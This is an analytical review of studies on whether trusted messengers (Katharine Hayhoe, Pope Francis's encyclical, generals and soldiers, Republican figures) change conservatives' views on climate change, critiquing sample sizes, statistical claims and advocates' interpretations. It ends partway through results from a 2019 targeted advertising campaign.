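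Information alone might be enough to change people's beliefs about climate change. Washington State University's *Knowledge of greenhouse gas effect shifts public opinion on global warming* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 651 people to an animated explanation of the greenhouse effect, a video about the consequences of climate change or no information. Only those who learned about the greenhouse effect reported a change in their beliefs. The animation was a 90-second cartoon that the Australian government had commissioned for schoolchildren, and it had no evangelical or conservative speaker. An hour-long lecture by a climate scientist of any faith might change beliefs much more.

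The students may also have wanted to please. They had just watched a lecture that a member of their faculty sponsored, and they could easily tell which answers the researchers hoped for. The results a month later reduce this worry but don't remove it, because the students were answering the same questions for the same study.

Another objection, from E. Calvin Beisner in The Christian Post's *What if evangelical students heard more than one side*, is that students who hear only one side of a debate will naturally move towards it. Beisner founded the Cornwall Alliance, a Christian group that denies that human-caused warming is dangerous, and Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb had called for a new evangelical alliance to counter groups like his. He is hardly neutral, but his objection is sound. Evangelicals outside the lecture hall also hear from sceptics, and neither study tested whether the gains would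 last after students heard a reply. If he is right, any competent lecturer would have produced a shift, which also weakens the case for matched messengers.

Beisner also complains that the 2019 paper didn't disclose that the speaker was the lead author's daughter, although Physics World did. Doug Hayhoe collected the Tyndale data himself, and a father has an obvious interest in his daughter's success as a speaker. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a replication by researchers with no connection to her would be more convincing.

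Asking students what persuaded them doesn't solve the problem. In *Role models, compatibility, and knowledge lead to increased evolution acceptance*, researchers asked students at a church university this question after a course on evolution. Of these students, 64% said that a role model who was a faithful member of their church had strongly influenced them, but 60% said the same of discussions of church doctrine and 57% of the evidence for evolution. The course supplied all three together, and people may not know which of them changed their minds.

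A better experiment would be fairly cheap because the recording already exists. Researchers could show it to all participants and randomly vary the introduction, telling some students that Hayhoe is an evangelical and others only that she is a climate scientist. They would have to exclude students who already recognised her, or have an unknown scientist give the lecture. Another group could watch a lecture on an unrelated subject. *Reducing Climate Change Denial and Increasing Support for Climate-Friendly Policies* used this kind of control, randomly assigning university students to videos about climate change or flu viruses. On a question that divides students evenly, detecting a ten-point difference between two introductions would take about 390 students for each. Measuring a matching effect would also require a non-evangelical audience.

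Sauer, Capps and colleagues (2021) did vary the speakers in *Six minutes to promote change*, although they ran the study at a large public university in the American South-East. They randomly assigned 184 students to one of three six-minute videos. One was an engaging lecture by the climate scientist J. Marshall Shepherd, another explained that 97% of climate scientists agree on climate change, and the third showed conservative politicians, religious figures, celebrities and military leaders calling the problem urgent.

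The video of public figures raised support for climate action more than the lecture did, and conservative students accounted for most of the difference, as the matching theory predicts. But only 19 conservatives saw the public figures and 18 saw the lecture. The public figures also called for action, whereas Shepherd explained the science, so the difference may be due to what they said rather than who they were. The consensus video did best on three other measures, including how risky students thought climate change was. These results don't fully support the paper's subtitle, which credits "people, not facts".

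### How far the students resemble evangelical adults

Houghton's students were more politically mixed than white evangelical voters, and over a third of them weren't evangelicals. Tyndale is a Canadian college, where American party loyalties should matter less. Dallas Baptist's students are the closest to the audience that campaigners worry about. Only 51% of them agreed at the start that the Earth is getting warmer. Pew found that majorities in every American religious group agree, so these students were probably at least as sceptical as evangelical adults on that question.

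They were also young. Younger Republicans support climate action more than older ones do, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Climate Change* (2019) describes evangelicals as becoming younger, less white and less sceptical. Conservative students can be open to climate science even without a matched speaker. In Sauer and colleagues' study, before watching any video, conservative students gave an average of 3.95 out of 5 when asked whether there was convincing evidence that humans are altering the climate.

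Students are also easier to reach. A college can show its undergraduates a lecture of up to 53 minutes, but an older evangelical who distrusts climate scientists has to choose to watch one and may stop after a few minutes. Campaigners would need to know how many such people a church or a video could reach before using the gains at Dallas Baptist to predict results outside a college.

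## Pope Francis's climate encyclical and conservative Catholics

Katharine Hayhoe's lecture reached students at three colleges. In June 2015 Pope Francis made a comparable appeal to more than a billion Catholics in *Laudato si'*, the first encyclical devoted to the environment. An encyclical is a pope's teaching letter to Catholic clergy and laity. The Church expects faithful Catholics to embrace it, although some of its more specific assertions count only as practical judgements. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical to AI, and *Receiving Magnifica Humanitas* (Holquin, 2026) discusses how Catholics received it.

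*Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States* (Schonfeld and Winter-Levy, 2020) separates two aims in Francis's encyclical. He wanted to change what Catholics believed about the facts, so he cited "a very solid scientific consensus" that the climate was warming. He also wanted them to see protecting nature as a religious duty, "not an optional or a secondary aspect of our Christian experience". He called for policies to cut carbon dioxide emissions drastically within a few years and stressed that climate change would hurt the poor most.

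American Catholics were already divided by party over climate change. Shortly before the encyclical appeared, the Pew Research Center found that 71% of them believed the planet was getting warmer, including over 80% of Catholic Democrats but only half of Catholic Republicans. About a quarter of Catholic Republicans thought humans were causing the warming. Yet Catholics in both parties were about equally likely to view Francis favourably, according to another Pew survey reported in the Catholic magazine America. So when Francis told conservative Catholics that their political allies were wrong, they were hearing it from someone they liked who had formal authority over their faith.

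Those allies, some of them also Catholic, answered quickly. Jeb Bush, then running for the Republican presidential nomination, said he didn't get his economic policy from the Pope. Former senator Rick Santorum said the Church would do better to leave science to scientists. Like Francis, Bush and Santorum shared a faith with conservative Catholics, but they also shared their politics.

### People who had heard of the encyclical and people who had not

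Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*, surveyed 2,755 Americans by telephone between 12 June and 2 July, 1,381 before the encyclical's release on 18 June and 1,374 after it. The sample included 711 additional Catholics, recruited to get more reliable estimates for that group.

In the first survey, 16% of people had heard that the Pope was planning an encyclical, and in the second, 29% had heard of the encyclical itself. Li and colleagues pooled the two surveys and compared the 851 people who had heard with the 1,904 who had not, adjusting for age, gender, race, education and use of liberal and conservative news media. Some of the "aware" group had therefore heard only of a plan, so they can't have been reacting to the published text.

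The main outcome combined three questions: how serious climate change is, whether humans are causing it, and whether most scientists believe it is happening. People who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned on average than people who hadn't, but they were more divided. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than those who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned. Answers about whether climate change would hit the poor hardest followed the same pattern. Catholics also showed this pattern, with no sign that sharing the Pope's faith made them more receptive.

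These differences were small. On a standardised scale, where zero means no relationship, the coefficient linking conservative politics to concern was −0.32, and the coefficient for the additional political divide among people who had heard of the encyclical was −0.11.

Li and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how credible Francis was when he spoke about moral obligations to address climate change. Catholics rated him higher than non-Catholics did. But conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical rated him lower than conservative Catholics who hadn't, while liberal Catholics who had heard of it rated him higher than those who hadn't. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that conservative Catholics felt torn between the Pope and their political side, and eased the conflict by deciding that he wasn't credible on this subject.

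The published coefficients link awareness of the encyclical to a wider political divide over the Pope's credibility among both Catholics and non-Catholics. The positive coefficient for the three-way interaction (0.08) implies that the divide widened less among Catholics. Shared faith may have preserved some, but not all, of his standing with conservatives.

The larger problem is that people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the encyclical. Those with strong views on climate change probably follow news about it more closely, and so were more likely to hear. To check this, Li and colleagues interviewed 602 people both before and after the release. Of these, 175 learned of the encyclical between interviews and 270 still hadn't heard of it by the second.

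The 175 people did not become significantly more polarised about climate change after they heard about the encyclical. Their ratings of the Pope again shifted along political lines, with a hint that conservative Catholics were less willing than other conservatives to rate him lower. Li and colleagues write that the encyclical "backfired" with conservatives, but their own follow-up gives little support for this on climate views, and rather more on the Pope's credibility.

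Asheley Landrum and colleagues analysed the same 602 people in a 2017 paper. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*, they found that the encyclical had no direct effect on beliefs about the seriousness of climate change or its harm to the poor. People who knew of the encyclical found Francis more credible, but liberals accounted for most of the gain. Among Catholics as a whole, awareness of the encyclical made no difference to his credibility on harm to the poor. Landrum said the Pope "excited his base". Both papers draw on one survey by one research centre, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

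### Evidence that the Pope persuaded people

Researchers at Yale and George Mason University, led by Edward Maibach, reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2015 report *The Francis Effect*. They surveyed the same people in March 2015 and in October, after the Pope's visit to the United States. The table shows the share who thought global warming was happening, as given in Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*. The last row is a calculation that assumes Catholics made up a quarter of the sample.

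| Group | March 2015 | October 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 62% | 66% | +4 points |
| Catholics | 64% | 74% | +10 points |
| Everyone else (estimated) | 61% | 63% | +2 points |

Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015) reports that the share of Catholics who were certain of it rose from 31% to 44%. If a Catholic leader had the most influence on his own followers, one would expect a bigger rise among Catholics. But the panel was not large. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans to Take Certain Activism Actions* (Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues, 2017) gives a final sample of 905, about 220 of them Catholic. If a fifth of those Catholics changed their answer between March and October, the margin of error on the ten-point rise is about six points either way.

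Other events in 2015 may also have changed Americans' views on climate change. The National Surveys on Energy and Environment recorded a jump in belief in global warming that year, and Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* lists severe droughts among the likely causes. In those surveys, 15% of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced and 3% said it had made them less convinced, according to the National Catholic Reporter. The percentages were the same among Catholics, which suggests the encyclical had no special influence on them. But in an October 2015 survey by researchers at Yale and George Mason, 20% of Catholics and 5% of non-Catholics said the Pope's position had influenced their views. Both results are weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

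Schonfeld and Winter-Levy examined whose views changed in the Yale and George Mason panel. They reasoned that Catholics who attended church at least weekly were the most likely to hear the message and take it seriously. Support for action on climate change rose significantly more in this group than among everyone else. Weekly attenders also became more likely to call global warming a religious issue (p = 0.067), and those who had doubted that warming was happening became more certain that it was than other doubters did (p = 0.079). Neither of the last two results is significant at the usual 5% level, and the panel's 220 Catholics can't have included many who both went to Mass every week and doubted global warming.

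Changes in support for climate action tracked changes in beliefs about the facts more closely than changes in whether people saw warming as a religious issue. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy conclude that the Pope's factual claims had more effect than his moral ones. But someone who comes to support climate policy for any reason may also become surer of the science, so it is uncertain which change caused the other.

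The panel also shows limits to what the Pope achieved. Myers and colleagues note that support for national climate policies changed only slightly. They found that already worried people who encountered more of the Pope's message became more willing to join a campaign and more likely to reward companies for their climate record, but found no such effect among less concerned people. Across the whole sample, the share who had contacted an official about global warming was 9.0% before and 8.8% after.

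These figures don't separate conservative Catholics from liberal ones. An average rise of ten points could include a small rise, no change or a fall among conservatives, so *The Francis Effect* doesn't contradict Li and colleagues on the group that matters most here.

### Experiments with a photograph and a news story

Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* describes an experiment in which Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and colleagues briefly showed a photograph of the Pope to some of the 1,212 American adults in a national sample. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was particularly strong among Republicans. Democrats who saw it felt more personally responsible for causing climate change and for reducing it.

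Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than any of the surveys. But the photograph contained no argument and had more effect on people who already knew the Pope's views, so it probably worked by reminding them of what they had already heard. People can also see climate change as a moral issue without accepting the science or supporting a carbon tax.

A second experiment produced mixed results. Myrick and Comfort (2019), in *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, gave 415 people a news story about either climate change or poverty, with or without the Pope in it. When the story featured him, Catholic Democrats supported climate policy more strongly, Catholic independents supported it less, and independents in general reported more negative attitudes and weaker intentions to act. The effects on Catholics' policy support appeared with both topics, so readers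 may have been responding to Francis himself more than to anything he said about the climate. The participants were spread over four stories, three political groups and two religious groups, so some comparisons must rest on very few people.

### Why the surveys and experiments disagree

Experimenters can choose who sees the Pope's message, but outside the laboratory few people heard from him directly. *New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical on climate change* (2015) found that in mid-July 2015 fewer than a third of Americans, and 40% of Catholics, knew of his efforts on global warming. Li and colleagues report that only 23% of the Catholics who knew had heard about the encyclical at Mass, which works out to about 9% of all Catholics. American bishops did little to help. Creighton University researchers reviewed more than 12,000 of their communications and found only several dozen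 that said climate change was real, according to Inside Climate News.

Most people who heard of the encyclical therefore heard of it through the news, often along with its critics. Li (2016) points out in *Even the Pope Has Difficulty Convincing People of Climate Change* that some conservative outlets attacked the Pope's credibility on climate change and on science in general. Schuldt's experiment showed the photograph without a reply from Bush or Santorum, so it measured the Pope's effect when unopposed, while Li and colleagues' surveys measured the combined effect of the Pope and his opponents.

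Timing may also matter. Li and colleagues finished interviewing two weeks after the encyclical's release, when the argument over it was fresh. Maibach's team conducted its follow-up in October, after a heavily covered papal visit, and Li and colleagues suggest that opinion may have shifted as the news became less contentious. If so, the early polarisation may have been temporary. But a 2022 Pew survey still found Catholic Democrats more concerned about climate change than Catholic Republicans, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

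### Marking down the speaker

People who hear a trusted speaker contradict their politics can change their view or lower their opinion of the speaker. Li and colleagues draw on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people are uncomfortable holding conflicting beliefs and look for the easiest way to resolve the conflict. For a conservative Catholic, deciding that the Pope is no authority on climate change is easier than breaking with fellow conservatives. Bush and Santorum had also shown how to dismiss his views on climate without rejecting him as a religious leader.

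Some loss of credibility would be reasonable even without any threat to identity. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that climate change is a serious danger and a 70% chance that Francis is a reliable judge of it. A reliable judge warns only if the danger is real, and an unreliable one warns half the time whether or not it is. The probability of hearing a warning is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. After hearing one, the listener should lower his estimate of the chance that Francis is reliable from 70% to 0.07 / 0.22, or 32%, but raise his estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to (0.07 + 0.015) / 0.22, or 39%.

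A fall in the speaker's credibility is therefore not enough to show that people are protecting their identity. The evidence is stronger if they also do not move towards his view at all. The follow-up interviews fit this pattern, but they included only 175 people who had newly heard of the encyclical, so they could easily have missed a modest change in concern.

The survey asked about the Pope's credibility on "moral obligations to address climate change", so a person who thinks no such obligations exist may have given a low score simply to register disagreement. Conservatives may also have been following Bush and Santorum, in which case the loss of credibility might not have occurred if Republican leaders had kept quiet.

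The evidence that conservatives rated the Pope lower is suggestive, and the evidence for why is weak. In a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign conservative Catholics to read the same climate message from either Francis or an unnamed author, with or without a Catholic Republican's reply. They would ask participants about the climate and the Pope before and after, and also how much they trust him on other subjects. Brookings reports that his stand on climate change, if anything, strengthened his support among Americans overall, so any damage may have been confined to conservatives and to this one issue.

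## Generals and soldiers warning about climate change

Republican politicians could tell conservative Catholics that climate change was outside the Pope's competence, but it is harder to say that about a general who warns that rising seas are flooding naval bases. The armed forces have a conservative reputation and a practical stake in climate change. *A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) cites a Defense Department report concluding that climate change threatens more than half of the bases essential to the military's missions. The naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, flooded about ten times a year as of 2017 and may flood 280 times a year by 2050.

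Only about a tenth of Americans have served in the armed forces, so a military speaker matches most conservatives because they admire soldiers rather than because they have served themselves. People can admire soldiers as members of their own political side, as security experts, or as public servants who stay out of politics, and each reason implies a different pattern of results.

### Military leaders and an unsigned appeal

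*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) reports the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of a military speaker. In July 2018, the researchers recruited 1,850 people through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to ten groups. Half the groups read that climate change threatened national security because it would drive migration and start conflicts over land and water. The other half read about threats to the environment, such as coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. Both messages called for energy efficiency and renewable energy.

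Within each half, the researchers changed only the speaker. They attributed the appeal to military leaders ("including generals and homeland security officers"), Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, climate scientists or nobody in particular. The last version was a no-source baseline, which Benegal and Scruggs's study of Republican politicians lacked. But it began "Some groups have recently argued", which still implied a source. A sceptical reader might have pictured environmental activists, and almost any named speaker could seem persuasive by comparison.

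The design was partly a response to a 2012 experiment by Myers, Nisbet and colleagues, in which a national security message not attributed to any speaker increased anger among people who doubted climate change. The researchers suspected that the claim needed a messenger with the standing to make it.

Attributing the message to military leaders, rather than leaving it unsigned, raised belief that climate change threatens national security by 0.23 points on a five-point scale when the message was about security and by 0.35 points when it was about the environment. Bolsen and colleagues write that military speakers helped especially with the security message, but their estimated effect was slightly larger for the environmental one.

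Military leaders had no clear effect on belief that climate change threatens the environment, that it is happening or that scientists agree about it. They raised support for clean energy laws by an estimated 0.09 points on a seven-point scale with the security message and 0.22 with the environmental one, but either gain could easily be due to chance.

Republicans responded to the security message, and the study is sometimes described, including by Motta and colleagues, as evidence that military leaders persuade Republicans. The results look different when both parties and both messages are considered. This table shows how much military leaders raised belief in a security threat, compared with the unsigned version.

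| Readers | Security message | Environmental message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.30 |
| Democrats | +0.28 | +0.57 | +0.43 |
| Matching effect | +0.19 | −0.44 | −0.13 |

On average, Democrats moved slightly more than Republicans. The margin of error on the average matching effect is about 0.43 points either way, so the experiment provides no evidence of an advantage among Republicans but doesn't rule out a modest one.

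The figure of 0.47 also depends heavily on the Republicans who read the unsigned security message. When the messages came from military leaders, Republicans' average ratings were nearly the same, at 2.56 for the security message and 2.61 for the environmental one. The gains differ because the unsigned versions averaged 2.09 and 2.48. An unsigned security warning may annoy Republicans, as the 2012 experiment suggests, or the roughly 55 Republicans who read it may have been unusually sceptical by chance.

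### Party leaders and scientists in the same experiment

That group also complicates other results. Its members were more inclined than the Republicans who read the unsigned environmental message to think that climate research is politically motivated and that human-caused climate change is a hoax. As a result, all four speakers appear to reduce both suspicions among Republicans when the message is about security, while three of the four appear to increase them when it is about the environment.

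Bolsen and colleagues report that Democratic leaders backfired with Republicans, raising both their suspicion of political motives and their belief in a hoax by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. But that happened only with the environmental message. With the security message, Democratic leaders reduced Republicans' suspicion of political motives by 0.5 points and their belief in a hoax by 0.3. The table averages the two messages to give a steadier estimate of each speaker's effect on Republicans, compared with the unsigned versions. The first two questions used five-point scales and the rest used seven-point scales.

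| Republicans' belief | Military leaders | Republican leaders | Democratic leaders | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change threatens national security | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| It threatens the environment | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Support for clean energy laws | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Climate change is happening | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Scientists agree that humans cause it | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
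| Climate research is politically motivated | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Human-caused climate change is a hoax | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The margins of error are about 0.35 points for the first two rows and 0.5 for the others, so only one number in the table clearly differs from zero: Republican leaders made Republicans less likely to think that climate research is politically motivated. Still, Republican leaders were the only speakers who moved all seven answers towards accepting climate science or acting on it. The study tentatively supports the view that Republicans find a Republican politician more persuasive than an appeal that names nobody.

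Replacing Democratic leaders with Republican ones raised Republicans' support for clean energy laws by about 0.1 standard deviations. The effect was about 0.4 standard deviations in Van Boven and colleagues' experiment with party sponsors, which used a much stronger cue from party elites.

Democrats responded about equally to leaders of the two parties. On most questions, their averages were already above 6 out of 7 before any speaker was named, so they could not rise much. But Democrats rated the security threat at only about 3.3 out of 5, and the leaders' party made almost no difference there either. This counts against the surprise explanation, which predicts that Democrats would also find Republicans more convincing.

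In the full sample, climate scientists' security message lowered belief that climate change is happening by 0.41 points compared with the unsigned version, a discouraging result that attracted attention. The message also lowered support for clean energy laws, perceived scientific agreement and belief in an environmental threat. The paper's discussion also lists a drop in belief in a security threat, but the results show almost no change (−0.04).

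Some of this decline probably comes from an uneven split of Republicans between the two groups. Judging from the published standard errors, roughly 70 Republicans read the scientists' security message and about 55 read the unsigned one. The extra Republicans would have lowered the average whoever was speaking. Within each party, the drop in belief that climate change is happening was smaller (0.32 points among Republicans and 0.17 among Democrats), and neither drop is distinguishable from zero. With the environmental message, scientists raised Republicans' estimate of scientific agreement by 0.54 points, a result the paper's discussion section omits.

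### How much could be chance

Bolsen and colleagues use one-tailed tests, which halve the p-value by counting only differences in a predicted direction, and they treat results up to p = 0.10 as significant. But they report differences in both directions, including several they hadn't predicted, so a speaker with no effect would produce a "significant" result about one time in five.

The full-sample analysis contains 56 comparisons (four speakers, two messages and seven questions). Of these, 17 looked significant, but about 11 would have even if the speakers made no difference. By the usual, stricter standard (two-sided 5%), 4 are significant, and chance would produce about 3. Among Republicans, 2 of 56 comparisons are significant by that standard.

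Military leaders' effect on belief in a security threat is more credible than most of the other effects because it appeared with both messages and in both parties. Effects that involve a single party, message and question are much less credible. Each group had about 55 Republicans, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting a speaker's effect on Republicans' view of the security threat only if that effect was at least 0.64 points. None of the observed effects was that large.

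### A soldier's article and a baseball article

Motta and colleagues used an ordinary soldier as the messenger instead of a general. They expected soldiers to seem less politically ambitious than senior officers, since both parties have used retired officers as spokespeople. In May 2019 they recruited 1,702 American adults through Lucid, an online survey company, and matched the sample to the population on characteristics such as age, education and region.

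Each participant read one short opinion article. The author was either a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American* or a soldier with ten years in the US Army writing in *The Military Times*. The articles discussed either environmental harms, such as extinctions and flooded cities, or harms to national security. A fifth group read about the history of baseball. On average, participants spent just over a minute on the page.

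They then answered questions about the cause of climate change, how dangerous it is and four policies, including limits on power plant emissions and tougher fuel standards. The researchers expected the soldier's security article to work best among conservatives, and they highlight a large gain among the strongest conservatives. In that group, the predicted share who believed humans cause warming was 16% after the baseball article and 38% after the soldier's security article. The share who thought climate change was very or extremely dangerous was 19% after the baseball article and 31% after the soldier's.

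These percentages are estimates for very conservative participants, not direct counts. They come from a statistical model that assumes the articles' effects change steadily from the most liberal participants to the most conservative. For participants in the middle of that scale, the model implies that the soldier's security article raised belief in human-caused warming by about eight points and didn't change concern.

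Even if the 22-point gain in belief is accurate, it combines the effects of the information, the security frame and the speaker, because the control group read about baseball rather than climate change. It therefore doesn't measure how much the soldier contributed.

### What the soldier added

The other three articles let us separate these effects. Motta and colleagues don't highlight the predictions for those articles, but we can calculate them from the published coefficients. This is the full set of predictions for the strongest conservatives.

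| Article | Believe humans cause warming | Think it very or extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Scientist on security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on security | 38% | 31% |

An article by a climate scientist about the environment raises belief by 16 points. Belief rises five more points if the scientist writes about security instead, and one more if a soldier writes the security article, for a total of 22. When the article is about the environment, a soldier raises belief by one point less than the scientist does.

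The results for concern are slightly more consistent with a messenger effect. The soldier did four points better than the scientist on security and four points worse on the environment. Averaged over the two subjects, they did equally well on both questions. A soldier may be more convincing than a scientist on security and less convincing on the environment, but the study can't show this reliably because the margin of error for comparing two articles among the strongest conservatives is probably at least 15 points either way.

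The paper's conclusion depends partly on a common statistical mistake. Compared with the baseball article, the soldier's security article significantly narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in belief about the cause of warming. The scientist's security article narrowed it somewhat less, and not significantly. This doesn't establish that the soldier did better than the scientist, because the difference between the two estimates (1.63 and 1.19 on the model's scale) is smaller than the standard error of either one. For concern, even the soldier's effect wasn't significant at the 5% level.

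Researchers would need about 2,000 strong conservatives per article to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point difference in concern between the soldier's and the scientist's security articles. Motta and colleagues had only about 340 readers per article across the whole political spectrum.

Advocates have nonetheless credited the soldier. In *New Research Shows Importance of Military Personnel Communicating the Risks*, a post for the Center for Climate and Security, Kodack writes that enlisted personnel "can be even more persuasive" than senior military leaders. The experiment didn't include a senior military leader, so it can't support that claim. A campaign that relied on this claim might pass over a willing general for no good reason.

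The soldier might have raised less concern than the scientist among liberals. The model predicts that 91% of the strongest liberals would be highly concerned after reading the scientist's security article, and 85% after reading the soldier's. This difference is uncertain too, and the model's assumption of a steady trend across the ideological scale may have created part of it.

A smaller study suggests the opposite about speakers. *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief* (Brown, 2020), an undergraduate thesis at Mississippi State University, tested messages about immigration, national security or climate science on climate sceptics. The speaker was either an academic or a practitioner, meaning someone who knew the subject from work experience. Practitioners were significantly more persuasive, and the theme made no significant difference. This suggests that sceptics may respond to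 practical experience, but it is weak evidence that they would respond to soldiers in particular.

The two larger experiments also produced conflicting evidence on whether scientists should discuss security. In Bolsen and colleagues' study, the security message seemed to backfire when scientists delivered it, but in the later study, conservatives responded at least as well to a scientist discussing security as to one discussing the environment. Both sets of results are noisy, so climate scientists have little reason to avoid the subject.

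### No clear gain in policy support

None of the articles changed conservatives' views on policy. On an index from 0 to 1, the strongest conservatives' predicted support was 0.51 after the baseball article and 0.50 after the soldier's security article. Motta and colleagues were surprised by this. They suggest this may be because their articles didn't propose any policy, and that conservatives might have responded to other policies, particularly ones protecting the military from climate change.

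The first suggestion looks weaker because, in the earlier experiment, a message that explicitly called for renewable energy still did not clearly increase support when it came from military leaders. The second is more promising, because neither study asked about spending on flood defences for military bases or anything similar. A conservative could accept a general's judgement that climate change endangers a naval base and still think a carbon limit is a bad way to protect it.

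The absence of an effect is more informative because participants answered immediately after reading, with no opposing speaker, when any effect on their views should have been strongest. Motta and colleagues acknowledge that people might forget such an article within days.

### Shared identity, expertise or neutrality

If conservatives trust soldiers as members of their own side, military speakers should persuade conservatives more than liberals on any aspect of climate change. If people trust soldiers as experts, they should persuade both groups, but mainly on questions about security. A reputation for political neutrality would also help with both groups, and should make climate research look less political.

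The evidence best fits the explanation that military leaders persuade through their expertise. They changed both parties' views of the security threat from climate change but had little effect on other beliefs. This happened even when the message discussed only the environment, perhaps because readers assumed that generals would only talk about droughts and wildfires if these affected the armed forces.

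The idea that military leaders persuade people because they seem neutral has less support. When military leaders gave the security message, belief that climate research is politically motivated fell by only 0.04 points, and when they gave the environmental message, it fell by 0.26. It fell by 0.56 points when Republican leaders, who are partisan, gave the security message.

Surprise could also play a part, as Motta and colleagues argue, because soldiers have a reputation for being conservative. That would explain why Democrats responded to military leaders, but not why the effect was mostly confined to security. Neither experiment measured whether the speaker surprised readers, or whether they saw the speaker as an expert, a neutral party or one of their own.

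The most direct check would be to test whether military speakers are most persuasive to people who trust the military. Motta and colleagues measured this trust only after people had read the articles, which could have changed their answers. In their main analysis, they instead divided people by ideology and assumed that conservatives trust soldiers more.

### Confidence in the military by party

That assumption holds today, but it depends on who is president. In June 2024, under President Biden, Gallup's *U.S. Confidence in Institutions Mostly Flat, but Police Up* found that confidence in the military was essentially the same in both parties. Overall, 61% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it. Two years later, under President Trump, the total was still 61%, but the parties were far apart. The table shows the June 2026 figures from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026),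 alongside confidence in veterans from the same poll, as reported in Maese's *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* (2026).

| Party | Confidence in the military | Confidence in veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 88% | 84% |
| Independents | 61% | 69% |
| Democrats | 42% | 61% |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats is 46 points for the military and 23 points for veterans. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* notes that Americans' confidence in institutions generally now depends on which party holds power.

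Surveys by the Reagan Institute, a conservative policy centre, show a similar split. Overall confidence in the military barely changed in the year to 2025, but it fell by more than ten points among Democrats and rose by about ten among Republicans (*Americans’ Confidence in Military Lowest Since 2018 As Support Grows For NATO*, 2025). The overall figure has since fallen. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military was 70% in 2018 and is now 41% (Seck, 2026, *America’s trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*). The *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) also found that fewer Americans than before were confident that the military could stay above partisan politics.

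Both experiments therefore took place when Americans viewed the military differently. In June 2018, a month before Bolsen and colleagues ran their study, 74% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military. Democrats responded at least as strongly as Republicans to military leaders then, but they might not today. Republicans have more confidence in the military now than they did in 2024, so a general might do better with them than the old results suggest. Both predictions are guesses, because nobody appears to have repeated either experiment since the parties' views of the military diverged.

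A retired officer may now be a safer choice than a serving one for an audience from both parties, since the partisan gap for veterans is half as large. In a 2025 survey that Maese cites, 78% of Americans said veterans put the country's interests ahead of personal or partisan ones. Veterans are also freer to speak because they no longer answer to a chain of command. The New Climate Voices advertising campaign used a retired general.

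Sincere speakers should be easy to find. In a January 2019 survey by Motta and colleagues, more than three-quarters of service members expected climate change to damage US bases, and nearly two-thirds expected it to cause military conflict over food and water. But general confidence in soldiers may not extend to what they say about the climate. Catholics in both parties liked Pope Francis too, yet conservatives who heard about his encyclical still seem to have rated him lower on climate change.

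## The New Climate Voices advertising campaign

*Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) tested matched messengers in a real campaign, using a month of online videos from New Climate Voices. The campaign had to reach people who were looking at something else, whereas participants in the experiments with generals and soldiers had agreed to read a short text.

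The videos had four speakers. Katharine Hayhoe, the scientist who lectured at the evangelical colleges, explained why her faith made her care about the climate. Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, said that rising seas were affecting at least 19 bases around the world. Bob Inglis, the former Republican congressman, argued that climate action could create jobs and didn't have to mean bigger government. Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a centrist think tank called the Niskanen Center, described how he changed his mind about climate change. He had once thought it was a liberal hoax, according to Partnership for Responsible Growth's *Conservatives Speak on Climate*.

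The advertisements ran on Facebook, YouTube and other websites from 19 July to 20 August 2019, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters. They appeared in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. The researchers chose mixed districts because they expected people who live among political opponents to be easier to persuade. They randomly assigned which zip codes within the districts would receive the videos.

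The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* reports that an advertising company aimed the videos at conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it. People in the treated group received about seven videos on average. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them in treated areas. The second sample included 540 Republicans, 418 Democrats and 502 independents.

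### Results among Republicans and Democrats

The table shows the results of the second survey, as reported by The Journalist's Resource. The margins of error are rough calculations that assume each party's respondents were split evenly between treated and untreated areas.

| Respondents and belief | Untreated areas | Treated areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: global warming is real | 33% | 40% | +7 points (±8) |
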